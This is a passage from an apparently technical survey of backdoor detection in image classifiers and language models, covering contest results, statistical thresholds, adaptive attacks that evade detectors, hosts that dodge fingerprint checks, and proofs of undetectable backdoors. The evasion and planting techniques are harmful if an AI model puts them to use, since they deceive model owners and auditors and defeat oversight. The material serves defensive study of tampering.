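Neither approach was always better. The linear classifier beat trigger inversion in round 11, but did much worse in round 13. Rounds 10 and 13 both tested object detection with pre-trained models, but round 10 had only two network designs and one dataset, while round 13 had several of each. From round 10 to round 13, the linear classifier's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.52, hardly better than guessing, while the AUC of trigger inversion, which examines each model's behaviour directly, fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

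Existing scanners took about 50 hours to examine one object detector because the trigger could affect so many combinations of objects, labels and positions. The limit in round 10 was ten minutes. Purdue designed a method for the task, ODSCAN, which cut the time to a few hundred seconds by quickly discarding the less promising combinations.

### How perturbation tests did

ICSI's team included Erichson and Mahoney, two of the inventors of the titration test, which measures how confident a classifier becomes on noisy images. However, the account of ICSI's detectors covers only weight statistics, not responses to noise, so it is unknown how well titration would have done on TrojAI's hidden models.

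SRI's detector for game-playing agents came closest to a successful perturbation test. In these rounds, an agent had to cross a small grid without stepping in lava. The detector computed how much a tiny change in each part of the agent's observation would change its logits, then gave these derivatives to a trained classifier. Clean agents reacted strongly to lava in their path, but backdoored ones sometimes didn't. In SRI's experiments, the detector's AUC was 0.99 on the first set of agents and 0.98 on a new set with randomised grids, without retuning. Few other TrojAI detectors transferred to a new round so easily. But the method measures sensitivity to changes in the input rather than inside the model, and the classifier needed labelled agents to train on.

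A team from the company Peraton used larger disturbances to catch triggered inputs while a model runs. It disturbed clean examples in various ways, recorded how the logits usually responded, and rejected any input that made them respond too differently. Reese and colleagues state that this worked best when the team disturbed the input instead of the model's internal parameters, but they give no figures for the comparison. A Boston University team tried dropout at test time, much as PSBD does, but the report gives no separate score for it.

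The Rayan AI Contest, organised by Sharif University of Technology in Iran, provides clearer evidence on internal perturbation. Entrants were given image classifiers and 1% of each one's training images, and had one minute per model to determine whether it was clean or backdoored. *No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-place entry.

The method runs clean images through the first part of the network. For each label in turn, it then adjusts the resulting activations for 100 steps to make the network as confident as possible in that label. The highest confidence scores should be similar across labels in a clean network, whereas the attacker's target label should stand out in a tampered one.

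The method tests whether the top score stands out by fitting an exponential distribution to the other scores, and flags the model if the top score's p-value is below 0.08. Suppose there are ten labels, the top score is 8 and the other nine average 2. Under an exponential distribution with mean 2, the chance of a single score of at least 8 is $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, so the model is flagged. But the largest of ten such scores would reach 8 about 17% of the time, so the test needs a correction for the number of labels.

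Nafisi and colleagues classified 78% of the hidden models correctly, compared with 79% for the winner. They started from a published method, Mm-Bd, which got about 60%. They improved it by trying different layers, image sizes and statistical distributions, and choosing those that best separated clean from backdoored models.

BAN, a similar method, detected 96.7% of backdoors in its developers' experiments. The models and attacks were different, so the gap between 96.7% and 78% doesn't show that BAN is better or that its results were inflated. But a tester using this kind of method on unfamiliar models can probably expect a rate closer to 78%, at least with one minute per model.

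### Recovering triggers from a language model

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge asked entrants to find the triggers planted in a language model, not to decide whether it had a backdoor. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organisers had planted 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. Entrants knew all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

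The organisers used two scores. The first, called REASR, measures how closely the model's output matches the target text when it receives the entrant's trigger. The second, recall, measures how closely the entrant's triggers match the planted ones. If $Y$ is the set of planted triggers for a target and $X$ is the set of guesses,

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} \mathrm{BLEU}(x, y) ,$$

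where BLEU measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. For example, if there were two planted triggers and the closest guesses scored 0.3 and 0.1, recall would be 0.2.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives one entrant's results and those of several baselines:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences similar to the training triggers | 0.14 | – |
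| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, best run | 0.167 | 0.987 |

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses gradients to shortlist replacements for each token, tries some of them, and keeps the one that makes the target text most likely. It could make the model produce almost any target, but its triggers were hardly closer to the planted ones than random sentences were. Maloyan and colleagues report the same pattern for the best entries, whose recall was about 0.16.

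This is a serious problem for trigger inversion in language models. If a search can find some input that produces almost any chosen text, finding one is very weak evidence that anybody planted a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues had the same difficulty when their gradient searches found jailbreaks instead of planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues found a trigger for one target much faster when they started the search from a known trigger for another, which suggests that the planted triggers do leave a shared trace. But a tester would need to know at least one trigger to use this.

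A 2024 contest at the IEEE conference SaTML also focused on finding triggers. *Competition Report* (2024) describes the search for universal jailbreak backdoors in safety-trained versions of LLaMA-7B. Such a trigger makes the model comply with any harmful request. Testers have no fixed target text to search for, so they have to judge whether the replies are harmful.

### Perfect scores on large language models

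The perfect AUC in TrojAI's first language model round seems to contradict these results. One of the detectors behind it, Purdue's BAIT, avoids the problem by searching for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply to ordinary prompts, then follows the most likely continuations. Training a backdoored model on a fixed target text makes each word of that text very likely to follow the previous one, even without the trigger. BAIT flags the model if it finds a continuation that stays very likely throughout. ConfGuard uses a similar idea, but BAIT can find the target text before an attacker uses the backdoor.

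This was easier because the organisers had planted the backdoors by training the models on exact pairs of triggers and replies, and the models had memorised the triggers as well as the replies. Given only the word "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two words. The organisers later switched to backdoors that change what a reply does, such as one that makes the model answer the question correctly and then advertise a fictional product in new words each time. A search for one fixed text can find much less in such a model.

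The round also had only 12 test models, so the error rates are very uncertain. If half of the models were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms could still have an actual false positive rate as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. The perfect score is very unlikely to be luck, since a random ranking of six clean and six backdoored models has only a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect.

TrojAI's testers then ran the best detector from each team on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Four of these detectors had perfect scores on the original test set. On the new models their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In the same kind of experiment on question-answering models, the triggers worked much less reliably than the originals, but the median AUC fell by less than 0.05.

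In another experiment, the testers trained simple classifiers to recognise from a language model's activations when its backdoor was active. The classifiers performed better when the organisers had trained the model with the target text immediately after the trigger (average AUC 0.998) than when they had placed it at a random later point (0.865).

### Fitting the organisers' models

NIST tested whether detectors generalized by running entries from each of three image-classifier rounds on the models from the other two. Many did well only on their own round. One team's detectors performed well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4, though all three rounds used the same task. The Perspecta–Purdue–Rutgers team did better. Some of its round 4 detectors also worked well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3.

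The detectors also overfitted their training models. In round 4, three early entries from the Perspecta–Purdue–Rutgers team scored very well on the training set but poorly on both hidden sets, test and holdout. The team's next entry did worse on the training set but better on the hidden sets, and passed the target. Results on the test and holdout sets were similar, so teams don't seem to have gained much from seeing their test scores repeatedly.

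The same organisers made all three sets by the same process, so results on the holdout set don't show whether a detector works on backdoors made by somebody else. They could also test only a tiny fraction of the models that process could produce. In one image round, the analysis covered around 300 of the roughly 900 million models allowed by the settings they controlled. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors worked well across different network designs and datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate, and to the details of the trigger.

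Adapting a detector to another kind of model was harder still. SRI's detector, based on the gradients of a model's weights on inputs with candidate triggers, had an AUC of 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on PDF malware detectors, but 0.51 on object detectors. Teams generally had to do substantial new work for each kind of model. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, presumably because different teams' detectors made different mistakes.

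Winning a round therefore showed that a detector could find withheld examples of backdoors similar to those it had trained on. This is still stronger evidence than a test by the detector's own developers. The multiple rounds also exposed failures that testing on a single dataset would have missed, such as the linear classifier's failure in round 13.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models remain an unsolved security problem. They argue that the number of possible inputs, and triggers based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation, make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". BAIT is a partial exception because it found fixed target texts in models with about 7 billion parameters without searching for the trigger. The programme didn't test models above 9 billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or agents, so the conclusion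 about today's largest systems is the researchers' judgement.

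## Setting a threshold and reporting the result

TrojAI mainly ranked detectors by AUC, which doesn't require a threshold, but a tester with one suspect model has to choose one. A 16-point drop in confidence means little until the tester knows how far confidence drops in clean models under the same noise.

### Building the null distribution

Statisticians call the spread of scores among clean cases the null distribution. To estimate it, the tester collects clean models with the suspect's architecture and a similar training history, then runs exactly the same test on each. If high scores are suspicious and there are $n$ clean models, the suspect's p-value is

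$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of clean models scoring at least as high as the suspect}}{n + 1} .$$

If two of 99 clean models score at least as high as the suspect, $p$ is 3%. This calculation assumes only that a clean suspect would come from the same population as the other clean models, and so would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve. The smallest possible $p$ with $n$ clean models is $1/(n+1)$, so a tester needs at least 19 clean models to reach 5% and 999 to reach 0.1%.

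*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that the guarantees behind such p-values hold on average over many testers, each with their own clean set, so an individual tester can have a higher false positive rate. If each tester sets the threshold just above the highest score among 19 clean models, the false positive rate averages 5%, but it exceeds 10% for about 14% of testers ($0.9^{19}$).

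A test with a false positive rate of $x$ has a $(1-x)^n$ chance of raising no false alarms on $n$ clean models. For 100 models and a rate of 3%, that chance is about 5%, so a test that raises no false alarms on 100 clean models could still have a false positive rate of nearly 3%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% at the same confidence level would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) used only four clean adapters. One of its detectors measures how much the size of the weight change varies between parts of an adapter. All 30 poisoned adapters scored higher than the four clean ones, for an AUC of 1. But the gap between the two groups was only about a third as wide as the spread among the clean adapters, so a fifth clean adapter could easily have scored as high as a poisoned one. By the formula above, the true false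 positive rate could be as high as 53%.

The threshold also failed on adapters of other sizes. Lelle set it on adapters of rank 16, where the rank is the inner dimension of the two thin matrices. The threshold missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32, even though the AUC was 1 at each rank. An adapter's configuration file states its rank, so a tester can set a separate threshold for each. Separate thresholds wouldn't have helped with a larger base model, where the AUC fell to 0.65.

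### Choosing the threshold before seeing the suspect

A tester who looks at the suspect model's results first can nearly always find a threshold, noise strength or score that makes the model look tampered with. Suppose the tester tries five noise strengths with four scores each and uses a 5% threshold every time. If the 20 results were independent, a clean model would fail at least one of them 64% of the time. In practice the results are correlated, so the figure is lower, but still well above 5%. (Taking the best of many noise draws causes the same bias in sandbagging tests.) One remedy is to run all 20 combinations on every clean model, record each model's most suspicious result, and compare the suspect's most suspicious result with those.

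Committing to a threshold in advance takes almost no effort, but sticking to it is harder. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, registered a hash of their plan for one detector before running it, so they could later prove that they hadn't changed the plan. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) registered a rule to claim an effect if a certain measure reached 0.30 and make no claim at 0.15 or below. The result was 0.068, so the paper makes no claim, but it admits that the researchers felt tempted to relax the threshold.

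### When tampering is rare

Suppose a hub hosts 10,000 adapters, of which 10 are tampered with. A test that detects 90% of tampering and has a 5% false positive rate will flag 9 tampered adapters and about 500 clean ones. Its precision, the share of flagged adapters that are tampered with, is 1.8%. If checking each flagged adapter takes an hour, one person will need about three months to find all nine tampered ones.

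In general, if a share $\pi$ of all models is tampered with, and the test has detection rate $d$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} .$$

Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms and raise precision to 47%. Detecting the tenth tampered adapter would raise precision much less.

The same test is far more useful to an auditor who already has good reason to suspect a particular model. If the auditor puts the probability of tampering at 50%, a positive result from the original test, with its 5% false positive rate, raises it to 95%.

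In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting network intruders. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000.

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that look for hijacked AI agents in records of the agents' tool calls. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct. That share rose to 11.7% when all the harmless sessions in the test set were ordinary, and fell to 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. For the same reason, a tampering test calibrated only on well-behaved clean models would probably look better than it is.

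Tampering may be rarer in practice than in most published experiments. About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, and attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases in the 11 evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision, but warns that it is misleading if the test set contains too many attacks. Nobody knows what share of models on public hubs have been tampered with, so a report should give the precision for several plausible shares.

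A common way to choose a threshold also ignores how rare poisoning is. When clean and poisoned scores overlap, *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) picks the threshold that maximizes the detection rate minus the false positive rate. By this rule, a threshold with 90% detection and 5% false positives (a difference of 85 points) beats one with 60% detection and 0.1% false positives (59.9 points). On the example hub, the first threshold gives 9 true alarms and 500 false ones, while the second gives 6 true alarms and 10 false ones.

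A hub could instead limit the expected share of false alarms among the adapters it flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\alpha}{m} ,$$

then flags the first $k$ adapters. With $\alpha$ at 10%, flagging nine of 10,000 adapters requires p-values of 0.00009 or less, and therefore about 11,000 clean adapters for comparison. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that these p-values depend on one another, because they all use the same clean set, but that established procedures can still control the share of false alarms.

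The only realistic source of so many adapters is the hub, and some of those may be poisoned. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that such contamination usually makes a test too conservative. Poisoned adapters in the reference set tend to have high scores, which makes a poisoned suspect stand out less. False alarms can increase if the poisoned adapters score lower than the clean ones, which could happen if the tester expects tampering to cause fragility but it causes rigidity instead.

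### Harmless changes that look like tampering

Authorised changes can shift a model's confidence just as tampering does:

- Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model and can make it much more confident on its new task.
- Quantisation moves a model away from its original in much the same way as random weight noise.
- Pruning sets small weights to zero. Additive noise disturbs those zeros and relative noise doesn't, so the two may give different verdicts on the same pruned model.
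- Recalibration changes the temperature, and with it the size of any drop in confidence.

Suppose the average confidence drop is 10 points for clean original models and 14 for authorised fine-tunes, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. A threshold of 14, set using only the originals, flags 2.3% of originals and half of the fine-tunes. Raising the threshold to 18 reduces false alarms on fine-tunes to 2.3%, but the test then misses a tampered original with a drop of 16. A separate null distribution for each kind of model works better, provided the tester knows which kind the suspect model is.

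Even with a perfect null distribution, the test can't show whether a change was authorised, because someone could make the same edit to the weights with or without the owner's permission. To establish authorisation, the tester needs records such as a signed log of who changed the model and why.

### Natural trojans

A clean model can also have a weakness that looks like a backdoor, called a natural trojan. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that natural trojans are widespread in clean models and as dangerous as planted ones. Tests that disturb neurons can find them. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) notes that ABS, which stimulates one neuron at a time, found natural trojans in a network trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images.

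TrojAI's testers looked for natural trojans among clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged. These models made up between 1% and 14% of the clean models in each of the first 12 rounds. To find out what the misjudged models had in common, the testers compared the models' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models.

In rounds 4 and 5, the misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to fool it. No other setting stood out in round 4. In round 5, half of the 36 misjudged models had learned from the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 used. These links are tentative, because about one setting in 20 would stand out by chance and the pattern varied between rounds. Still, a tester should include adversarially trained models in the clean set if the suspect might be one.

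The testers also tried to create triggers for the traffic-sign classifiers in round 11. They optimised patches of three sizes, placed either on the sign or in the background, to make each model give a wrong label. Large patches worked on both clean and backdoored models. Small patches on the sign, which resembled the planted triggers, sometimes worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored models, often because the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. With those cases excluded, no small patch on the sign exceeded 80%, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

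Natural trojans were weaker than planted ones in these models, contrary to the 2022 claim that they are equally dangerous. The success rate of a small recovered trigger may therefore help distinguish the two. Reese and colleagues conclude from this experiment that natural trojans didn't seem to distort the competition's scores, but elsewhere in their report they say that natural trojans often caused false positives.

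A model can have a natural weakness that doesn't involve a patch. The testers trained a classifier on satellite images and found that its error rate on military facilities differed greatly for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The difference was more than 14 standard errors, far too large to be explained by the many time windows they had searched. An adversary could exploit such a pattern without modifying the model.

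A perturbation test can't measure intent. Neuron noise that pushes most images to one label shows that the network is easily pushed to that label, but not whether the cause was an attacker, an unbalanced dataset or a shortcut the network learned by itself. The cause matters a great deal to someone about to accuse a supplier of tampering, though it may not matter much to someone deciding whether to use the model.

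### Combining tests

Suppose two tests each detect 90% of tampered adapters with a 5% false positive rate, and their mistakes are independent. If the hub flags only adapters that fail both, it detects 81% of the tampered ones with a false positive rate of 0.25%. That leaves about 8 true alarms and 25 false ones, for a precision of 24%. If instead a clean adapter that fails the first test has a 50% chance of failing the second, there are about 250 false alarms and precision falls to 3%.

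Averaging scores has the same limitation. If $n$ scores have errors with standard deviation $s$ and correlation $\rho$ between each pair, the standard deviation of the average error is

$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}} .$$

Averaging four independent tests halves the standard error of a single test. If the tests have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, averaging four reduces the error by only 12%, and averaging a hundred reduces it by only 16%.

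For each of the first nine rounds, TrojAI's testers combined the best detectors using two methods that learned how much weight to give each detector. In every round, at least one combination beat all the individual detectors on the models used to fit the combinations, but on the holdout models this happened in only five rounds. In round 8, one combination had a cross entropy of 0.70 on the holdout models, slightly worse than always answering 50%, while the best single detector scored 0.40.

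The testers blamed overfitting and the similarity of the detectors, whose outputs had average correlations of 0.68 to 0.87. Some of that correlation is harmless, since good detectors should agree when they are right. But teams often submitted several versions of the same detector, and these probably made many of the same mistakes.

Choosing detectors from different teams worked better. The testers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and measured cross entropy on the holdout models (lower is better):

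| Detectors combined | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors | 0.148 (17 detectors) | 0.203 (7) |
| A small selection from different teams | 0.149 (5) | 0.218 (4) |
| Best single team | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Worst single team | 0.380 | 0.329 |

In round 3, the 12 detectors left out of the small selection added almost nothing.

A second test can be useful even when its scores correlate strongly with those of the first. Lelle also built a detector that adds phrases to prompts and checks how the adapter responds. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with those of the weight-based detector. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, it missed six poisoned adapters, all of which the weight-based detector caught. Testers should therefore look at which cases each test gets wrong. Flagging a model that fails either test increases detection, but it also combines the false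 alarms of both tests, and four clean adapters are too few to measure how often those occur.

### What to report and what to do next

A report on a perturbation test should state:

- which question the test addressed, and the hash of the file if the tester had it
- how many clean models the tester used, where they came from, and how they resemble or differ from the suspect
- the inputs, the type and location of the disturbance, every strength, the number of random draws and their seeds
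- the number format and hardware, since rounding alone can change some answers
- the score, which direction counts as suspicious, the threshold, and when the tester fixed it
- the suspect's score and p-value, with the test's detection and false positive rates and their margins of error
- every other test the tester tried, including those that found nothing
- the precision at several plausible rates of tampering

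After a positive result, the tester should repeat the test with new seeds and inputs. This guards against a chance result, but a clean model with an unusual training history will fail again. The tester should then check the records for an authorised change and compare the weights with those of the base model, if it is available. After that, searching for the trigger can provide evidence that others can check. Until then, the tester should conclude only that the model responds unusually. Trying to repair the model straight away is risky because, as *TRIGS* (2023) points out, removing a backdoor that doesn't exist needlessly damages a good model.

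A negative result means little unless the tester knows what kinds of tampering the test can detect. To find out, the tester can plant backdoors of several kinds and strengths in clean models of the same design and measure how many the test detects. If it detects 90% of them with a 5% false positive rate, a negative result lowers a prior probability of tampering of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500, but only for tampering similar to the planted backdoors. If a missed backdoor could do serious harm, the operator should also monitor the model's inputs and outputs while it runs, and repeat the test whenever the weights change.

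## What a tamperer who knows the test can do

Most of the detection rates given so far come from tampering not designed to pass the test. An adaptive adversary is a tamperer who knows how the test works and designs the tampering to pass it. Researchers have repeatedly defeated backdoor detectors with tampering trained to evade them, a history that Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) describe as a game of cat and mouse in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*.

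### Attacks that the defenders ran themselves

The IBD-PSC, CLIBE and BAN papers all report attempts to beat their own tests. Hou and colleagues trained networks to evade IBD-PSC, which amplifies a network's normalisation layers and flags images on which the network stays confident. They used three kinds of backdoor and four settings for how heavily training was weighted towards evasion. The AUC stayed at or above 0.979 for two of the backdoors, but fell from 0.984 to as low as 0.819 for WaNet, which slightly warps the image.

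Hou and colleagues attribute IBD-PSC's resistance to its choosing layers separately for each network, so that it usually amplifies different layers from those the attacker trained against. Of the four settings tested, the one that put the least weight on evasion unexpectedly gave the worst result, so four may be too few to find the true worst case. Hou and colleagues concede that stronger attacks may come and advise using only trusted models and training resources.

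CLIBE detects backdoors by changing a text classifier's weights and checking whether its answers cluster. Zeng and colleagues attacked it in three ways. One attack targeted the clustering score. Across 240 backdoored models, CLIBE still caught more than 90% of those whose trigger was machine-written text or writing style, but only a little over 70% of those whose trigger was sentence structure. The other two attacks tried to keep the backdoor out of the layer that CLIBE changes. CLIBE caught 97% of 36 models under one of these attacks and all 20 under the other, with false positive rates of 4% to 5%.

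Poisoning less of the training data also made backdoors harder to detect, but less reliable. When Zeng and colleagues cut the poisoned share from 10% to 1%, CLIBE's detection rate on one kind of backdoor fell to 80%, and the trigger's success rate fell from 97% to 85%.

The evidence for BAN is weaker. Xu and colleagues tested it on two existing attacks that make triggered and clean images look alike inside the network, and report that it resisted both. For one of these attacks, Neural Cleanse detected none of the 20 backdoored networks. But neither attack targeted BAN's main tool, worst-case noise on the neurons, so the experiment doesn't show how well BAN would work on a network trained to withstand that noise.

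### Check queries that give themselves away

A dishonest host can keep a copy of the original model, use it to answer any query that looks like a check, and answer all other queries with the altered model. This is easier than hiding the tampering in the weights. Hoque and colleagues prove that sensitive fingerprints, which owners choose because their answers change easily, help the host evade checks this way.

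Suppose somebody modifies the model at random, drawing from some set of possible modifications. Let $a$ be the average probability that this changes the answer to a check query, and $b$ the same for an ordinary query. The margin is $D = a - b$. The theorem states that some rule can tell the two kinds of query apart with a balanced accuracy of at least

$$\frac{1 + D}{2} .$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of check queries that the rule recognises and the share of ordinary queries that it does not flag. Guessing gives 50%.

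One such rule is enough to prove the theorem. For each query, the rule draws a random modification and labels the query a check if the modified model and the original disagree. It correctly identifies a share $a$ of the check queries and a share $1 - b$ of the ordinary ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore $(a + 1 - b)/2 = (1 + D)/2$, and the best possible rule does at least as well.

IBSF, a method from 2024, looks for images near the point where the boundaries between several labels meet. Its images changed label in 45.8% of tests on modified classifiers, compared with 7.1% for ordinary images. This gives a $D$ of 0.387 and a guaranteed balanced accuracy of 69%.

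In practice, detectors did far better than the guarantee. Hoque and colleagues trained detectors on the classifier's logits and internal activations, and for some methods on features of the image itself. When the host knew which fingerprinting method the owner used, the average AUC was at least 0.989 for each of the five methods tested. VerIDeep's images have a $D$ of only 0.059, which guarantees just 53%, yet the detector recognised 99.8% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary images. Much of what makes these images recognisable must therefore come from how the method makes them, and only part from their sensitivity.

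The last column of the table gives the number of queries the owner needs for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels when the host filters out the queries it recognises.

| Check queries | Labels changed, no filtering | Queries needed with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4% | at least 708,000 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 2,589 |
| VerIDeep | 13.0% | 151,400 |
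| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 221 |

Without filtering, about 30 SDBF images would be enough. If the host filters them, ordinary images become the best choice, and any other kind would take more than ten times as many. The host can't filter ordinary images too, because it would then have to give its ordinary customers the original model's answers.

Hiding which method they use helps some owners. Hoque and colleagues tested detectors that were not trained on the owner's method. The detectors recognised only 54% of PublicCheck's images and 66% of MiSentry's, but at least 98% of the images from each of the other three methods. In the owner's best case, a host prepared for MiSentry recognised a quarter of PublicCheck's images, and 66 queries were enough for the owner.

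Disguising the queries makes the test less sensitive. MiSentry already keeps the model's uncertainty about its query images within a range typical of ordinary images. In one network, narrowing that range reduced the share of queries that the host recognised from 95.0% to 72.4%, but it also reduced the share of labels that changed from 26.8% to 17.6%.

Hoque and colleagues then designed their own method, MAZE, which also keeps the activations close to normal. The host recognised 60% of MAZE's queries, but about a quarter of the queries were ordinary images that MAZE had failed to modify. The host recognised 76% of the rest. These modified images changed label 7.2% of the time, hardly more often than ordinary images, so using them would only reduce the number of queries the owner needs from 221 to 216.

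The theorem implies that queries indistinguishable from ordinary ones can't be more sensitive on average. Queries could still be somewhat more sensitive and hard to detect, because a $D$ of 0.1 guarantees the host only 55% accuracy in telling them from ordinary ones. The host can detect all the methods tested much more accurately than that guaranteed minimum. The experiments covered only image classifiers that return just labels, but the proof also applies to prompts for a language model, and ESF's gibberish prompts would presumably be easy to spot.

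### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

For some models, there is proof that no perturbation test can work. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. The key lets the company change any application slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

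A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a vanishingly small advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The definition has a weaker version, in which the tester can only query the model, and a stronger one, in which the tester has all of the model's weights.

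The stronger version rules out all the tests described so far that examine a model before use. Suppose a perturbation test flags a share $d$ of backdoored models and a share $f$ of clean ones. The test is itself an efficient algorithm, so $d - f$ can't exceed some tiny $\varepsilon$, whatever the threshold. If $d \le f + \varepsilon$ at every threshold, then

$$\text{AUC} \le 0.5 + \varepsilon .$$

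The choice between random noise, dropout, ablation and a search for the worst disturbance makes no difference. Any efficient test that did better would also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove the weaker version for any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. The backdoor relies on a digital signature check built into the model. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out that someone who inspects the weights can easily find that check, so the result limits detection by customers who can only query the model, not by auditors who have its weights.

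They prove the stronger version only for two simple kinds of network. One uses random Fourier features, a layer of randomly chosen cosine waves followed by a trained layer. The other has a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. In both, the first layer's weights are random numbers that training never changes, and the tamperer changes only how those numbers are drawn. The company could therefore prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still deliver a backdoored model.

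The proof for Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. The proof for ReLU networks assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) built the first of these with standard numerical libraries, so the attack doesn't require special cryptographic software. But its practical usefulness to an attacker is doubtful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than those the key provides.

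The theorem also concerns a tester who has only the model, so it doesn't rule out noticing something odd about a triggered input when the attacker uses one.

### How far the proofs extend

Nobody has proved the stronger version for ordinary trained networks of the kind that people download, but several groups have come closer.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that a developer can plant an undetectable backdoor in a network trained in any way, provided that the developer obfuscates every model before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but reveals nothing useful about how. The paper extends the result to language models under a further assumption about hiding messages in text. The results are theoretical because the form of obfuscation they need is far too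 slow for practical use. The proof doesn't cover ordinary checkpoints, which aren't obfuscated.

Choudhary and colleagues work with trained image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They prove that finding their backdoor is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of noticing that random data vary slightly more in one hidden direction. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model made by adding random noise to some of the original's weights. Eggen and colleagues object that such a clean model doesn't occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that the noise doesn't change the model's answers, so a sound backdoor detector shouldn't flag it. That is reasonable for someone looking only for backdoors, but an owner who wants to know about any unauthorised change would count the noise as tampering too.

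The proof also describes what happens as networks grow, and the paper's measurements suggest that real networks may be too small for it to apply fully. On photographs of house numbers, ResNet-18 labelled 94.3% of images correctly both originally and with the noise alone, but only 85.2% on average with the backdoor. A simple accuracy check would often distinguish the backdoored network from the one with only noise. It would not reveal the backdoor in the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3% and the trigger worked 99.6% of the time.

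Three existing detectors, all of which try to reconstruct the trigger, did badly on these models. On average, their detection rate differed from their false positive rate by only 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choudhary and colleagues didn't test BAN or any other method that disturbs neurons.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their backdoors in ResNet-18 and a vision transformer are undetectable. They argue that every trained network already contains internal directions that separate one class from another, and that an attacker can exploit one of these without adding anything foreign. If so, a tester would be looking for a slightly stronger version of a direction that every clean model also has.

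Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result about a different kind of backdoor, which lets the trainer take any input and find a very different one that gets almost the same response from the network. It doesn't produce an answer of the attacker's choice. The network can be deep, but its first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the $n$ numbers in each input into $m$ numbers. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the input numbers must be whole and within a limited range.

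For these networks, the total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring slowly growing factors. Even with unlimited computing power, a test's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most this distance. Backdoored models can be this close to honest ones because honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs. The trainer knows how to find them, which no examination of the model can reveal, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can find them efficiently.

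### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

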